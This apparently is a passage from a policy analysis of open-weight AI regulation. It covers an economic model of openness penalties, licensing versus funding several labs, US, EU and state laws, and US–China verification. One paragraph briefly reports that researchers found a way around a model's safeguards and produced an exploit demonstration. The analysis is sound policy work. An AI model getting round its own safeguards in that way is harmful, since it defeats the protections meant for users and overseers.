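*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls. Its example is a California law that required operating system providers to ask for users' ages during account setup. Many volunteer-run versions of Linux have no central accounts, so legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. By the same principle, a lab shouldn't have to monitor what strangers do with its weights. But the lab has complete control of the weights until it publishes them, so the principle also supports strict duties before release.

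Governments can also reward openness by buying open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* recommends that public buyers favour European open-weight models in areas such as cybersecurity and public services, except where closed models are materially better. This preference only influences labs that want government customers.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests giving the leading American labs the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the labs would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Users could then plan around American releases, which now come irregularly. However, a lab that valued its lead more than the exemption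 would decline, and labs allowed to cooperate on security might be tempted to cooperate on other things, such as what they withhold.

### When a rule on openness changes behaviour

Lawmakers can also spare open models some of the duties that apply to closed ones. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) calculates when this would persuade a lab to open its model. The lab chooses an openness between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). Another firm, the specialist, then adapts the model, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets an openness threshold θ (theta) and a penalty p, the extra cost to a lab that falls below the threshold.

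The lab opens as far as the threshold, rather than staying closed, if

p ≥ θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

- α₁ is the adapted model's performance, which also equals the total revenue.
- δ is the share of revenue that the lab keeps if it stays closed.
- ε is the benefit to its reputation from full openness, as a share of revenue.
- c is the hosting cost that full openness saves, also as a share of revenue.
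- α₀ is the original model's performance, which also sets the cost of preparing a fully open release.

Suppose the revenue is 100 and a closed lab keeps 60. Full openness would add 10 in reputational value and save 5 in hosting, but cost 80 to prepare. The lab would lose 60 − 10 − 5 + 80 = 125 by opening fully, and proportionately less by opening partly. If it stays closed, its profit is 55 before any penalty.

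| Openness required | Loss from complying | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | Stays closed and pays | Complies | Complies |
| 0.4 | 50 | Stays closed and pays | Stays closed and pays | Complies |
| 0.6 | 75 | Stays closed and pays | Stays closed and pays | Withdraws the model |

A rule that requires a lot of openness but carries a small penalty costs the lab money without making its model more open. If the penalty is also large, the lab leaves the market because it would lose money whether or not it complied.

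The example keeps revenue fixed, but in the full model openness also helps the specialist improve the AI model, by up to about half a unit of performance. For a weak model with a performance of 0.1, that gain is large, and some rules leave both firms better off. For a model with a performance of 1, Qiu and colleagues find rules that increase openness and performance but move profit from the lab to the specialist. The required penalty rises with the original model's performance, so a given rule has less effect on stronger models.

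This last result depends partly on the assumed cost of preparing a release. At full openness, that assumed cost equals everything the original model would earn without adaptation. Uploading weights costs far less, although safety work on a dangerous model might be expensive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out competing labs and the harm from misuse.

Their formula helps explain why the EU's exemption gives near-frontier labs little reason to publish their weights. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a lab with such a model has the same duties whether or not it releases the weights, and p is effectively zero.

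### Fewer deciders or more suppliers

Licensing and international agreements reduce the number of labs that can decide alone to publish a dangerous model. Public funding for several independent open developers increases that number, so that users don't depend on a few companies. The next table shows the conflict between these policies for the same harmful release as before, assuming that each lab has an independent 30% chance of stopping publication of its weights this year.

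| Independent labs | At least one publishes the harmful model | The same, if one authority must also approve | All of them stop publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 5% | 9% |
| 3 | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 58% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | Under 0.001% |

The first few labs do most to secure the supply of weights. Going from one lab to three cuts the chance of losing all of them from 30% to 3%. Going from five to ten barely affects supply but raises the chance of a harmful release by 24 percentage points. A government that wants a reliable supply should therefore fund a few independent labs with different chips, base models and, if possible, home countries.

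An approval authority reduces the conflict. The chance of a harmful release can't exceed 16%, the chance that the authority makes a mistake, however many labs there are. But the authority can also stop every lab at once, so the supply again depends on a single decision.

Authorities may also act on thin evidence. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, writes that the June order against Anthropic came after Amazon researchers reported a way around one model's safeguards. The researchers had used this method to find several minor, already known vulnerabilities and to produce one exploit demonstration. Provos also argues that a licensing system would bind law-abiding American companies while open models spread beyond its reach.

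*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier labs to release small "analog" models to support basic research on how models work. This would give researchers more models to study without advancing the open frontier. It would do little for a company that needs a strong model of its own.

### Preparing for releases that nobody can stop

Some policies reduce the harm from any dangerous model, including one that a foreign lab publishes or a thief leaks. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Even if a model explained how to make a virus, the user would still need the genetic material, and a DNA supplier can check the sequence and the customer. Screening follows the weakest-link rule, though, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

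Petropoulos and colleagues also want stronger cybersecurity standards for power grids and other critical infrastructure. They want regular exchanges between AI institutes and bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers already review how new technologies affect the chemical weapons treaty.

Faster patching would shorten the period when attackers can exploit a flaw whose fix is already public. Epoch's researchers exploited such a flaw in Firefox. Governments could pay maintainers to check reports and ship fixes, since a shortage of people is now the main cause of delay. They could also require suppliers to deliver updates automatically. These measures would not help much with equipment that nobody can update, or against a new virus.

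### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most detailed rules. Besides the limit on systemic risk, the AI Act's open-source exemption excludes models that their developers monetise, Qiu and colleagues note. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed general-purpose models. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release.

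California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires developers to seek permission before publishing weights. Quick reporting also works better for hosted models, which developers can monitor.

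Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The government runs a voluntary review of new models, but MacCarthy says it apparently excludes open weights, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. He thinks this is illogical, since a developer's plan to publish a model doesn't make it less dangerous. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

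Their comparison of the three main federal bills includes no special rule for open weights in any of them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

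Approval under the MONITOR Act would come before publication, so a refusal could stop a release of open weights. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. The bill would also introduce civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

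*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on an earlier bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such an order would come too late for weights already public.

Other drafts differ on how easily the government could act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September proposal that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory evaluations before deployment.

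Congress is also considering legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Congress could therefore encourage American labs to publish their models while also giving officials the power to stop them. The two aims are compatible if officials block only models that fail a test, but the bills would have to make that clear.

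### A foreign lab that publishes anyway

Even if the United States adopted all of these policies, a Chinese lab with no American offices could still publish a model that would fail an American test.

| American policy | Effect on the foreign release |
|---|---|
| Approval before release | Can't stop it, but can stop American companies from hosting the model |
| Liability | Little, unless the lab has assets or customers in the United States |
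| Published frameworks and incident reports | Only if the law covers the lab and officials can enforce it |
| Government purchasing rules | The lab loses American public customers |
| Power to shut down models | Can stop American hosts, but not copies on private machines |
| Public funding for American open models | Doesn't stop it, but gives users an alternative |
| Faster patching and DNA screening | Reduces the harm wherever the model came from |

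MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open model could still work, because attackers would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares the ban to gun control, which he says makes people safer even though some criminals still get guns.

The comparison understates how easily weights spread, because copying a file costs almost nothing and the owner keeps the original. Pressure on cloud companies would work much better for a model as large as Kimi K3 than for one like Muse Spark Open, which people can run at home. A ban would also take open models away from defenders such as Hugging Face's security team.

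MacCarthy accepts that offshore servers and foreign labs remain out of reach, and says the remedy is international cooperation, particularly with China.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to verify

MacCarthy expects that the United States and China can cooperate where their common interest is clear, narrow and technical. They already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He would also make American safety reviews a condition of access to the US market for every model, which would give China a reason to negotiate. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

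If the two governments agreed not to allow the release of models above some level of danger, a violation would be easy to spot, since anyone could download the weights. But by then neither government could undo it. Inspectors would have to check several things earlier:

- which finished models are above the agreed level, including ones that the labs use only internally
- whether the labs tested those models with their safeguards removed
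- whether the labs protect the weights well enough to prevent a theft, or a deliberate release disguised as one
- which lab made a model that appears online anonymously

China already has part of this system, because its labs must register before they publish. The United States could not offer the same notice in return while its own review excludes open weights. Each government would also worry that inspectors might learn how its best models work.

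Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show why unreleased models matter. They study how fast two firms develop AI, not whether they publish it, but think their results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the stronger firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Keeping pace with safety together is at least as profitable as racing together if

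effective risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The right side is the extra profit growth from racing. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Racing then adds 10 percentage points to annual profit growth, so restraint is worthwhile if the effective risk is at least 10% a year.

Even then, each firm may be tempted to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, they could do either, depending on what each expects of the other. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain. An agreement that covered only published weights would not solve this problem, because each government would still have to guess which models the other's labs had finished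 but not released.

An agreement between two governments would not be enough, because France and the United Arab Emirates also have labs that publish weights. Both countries would have to join before their labs reached the level it sets.
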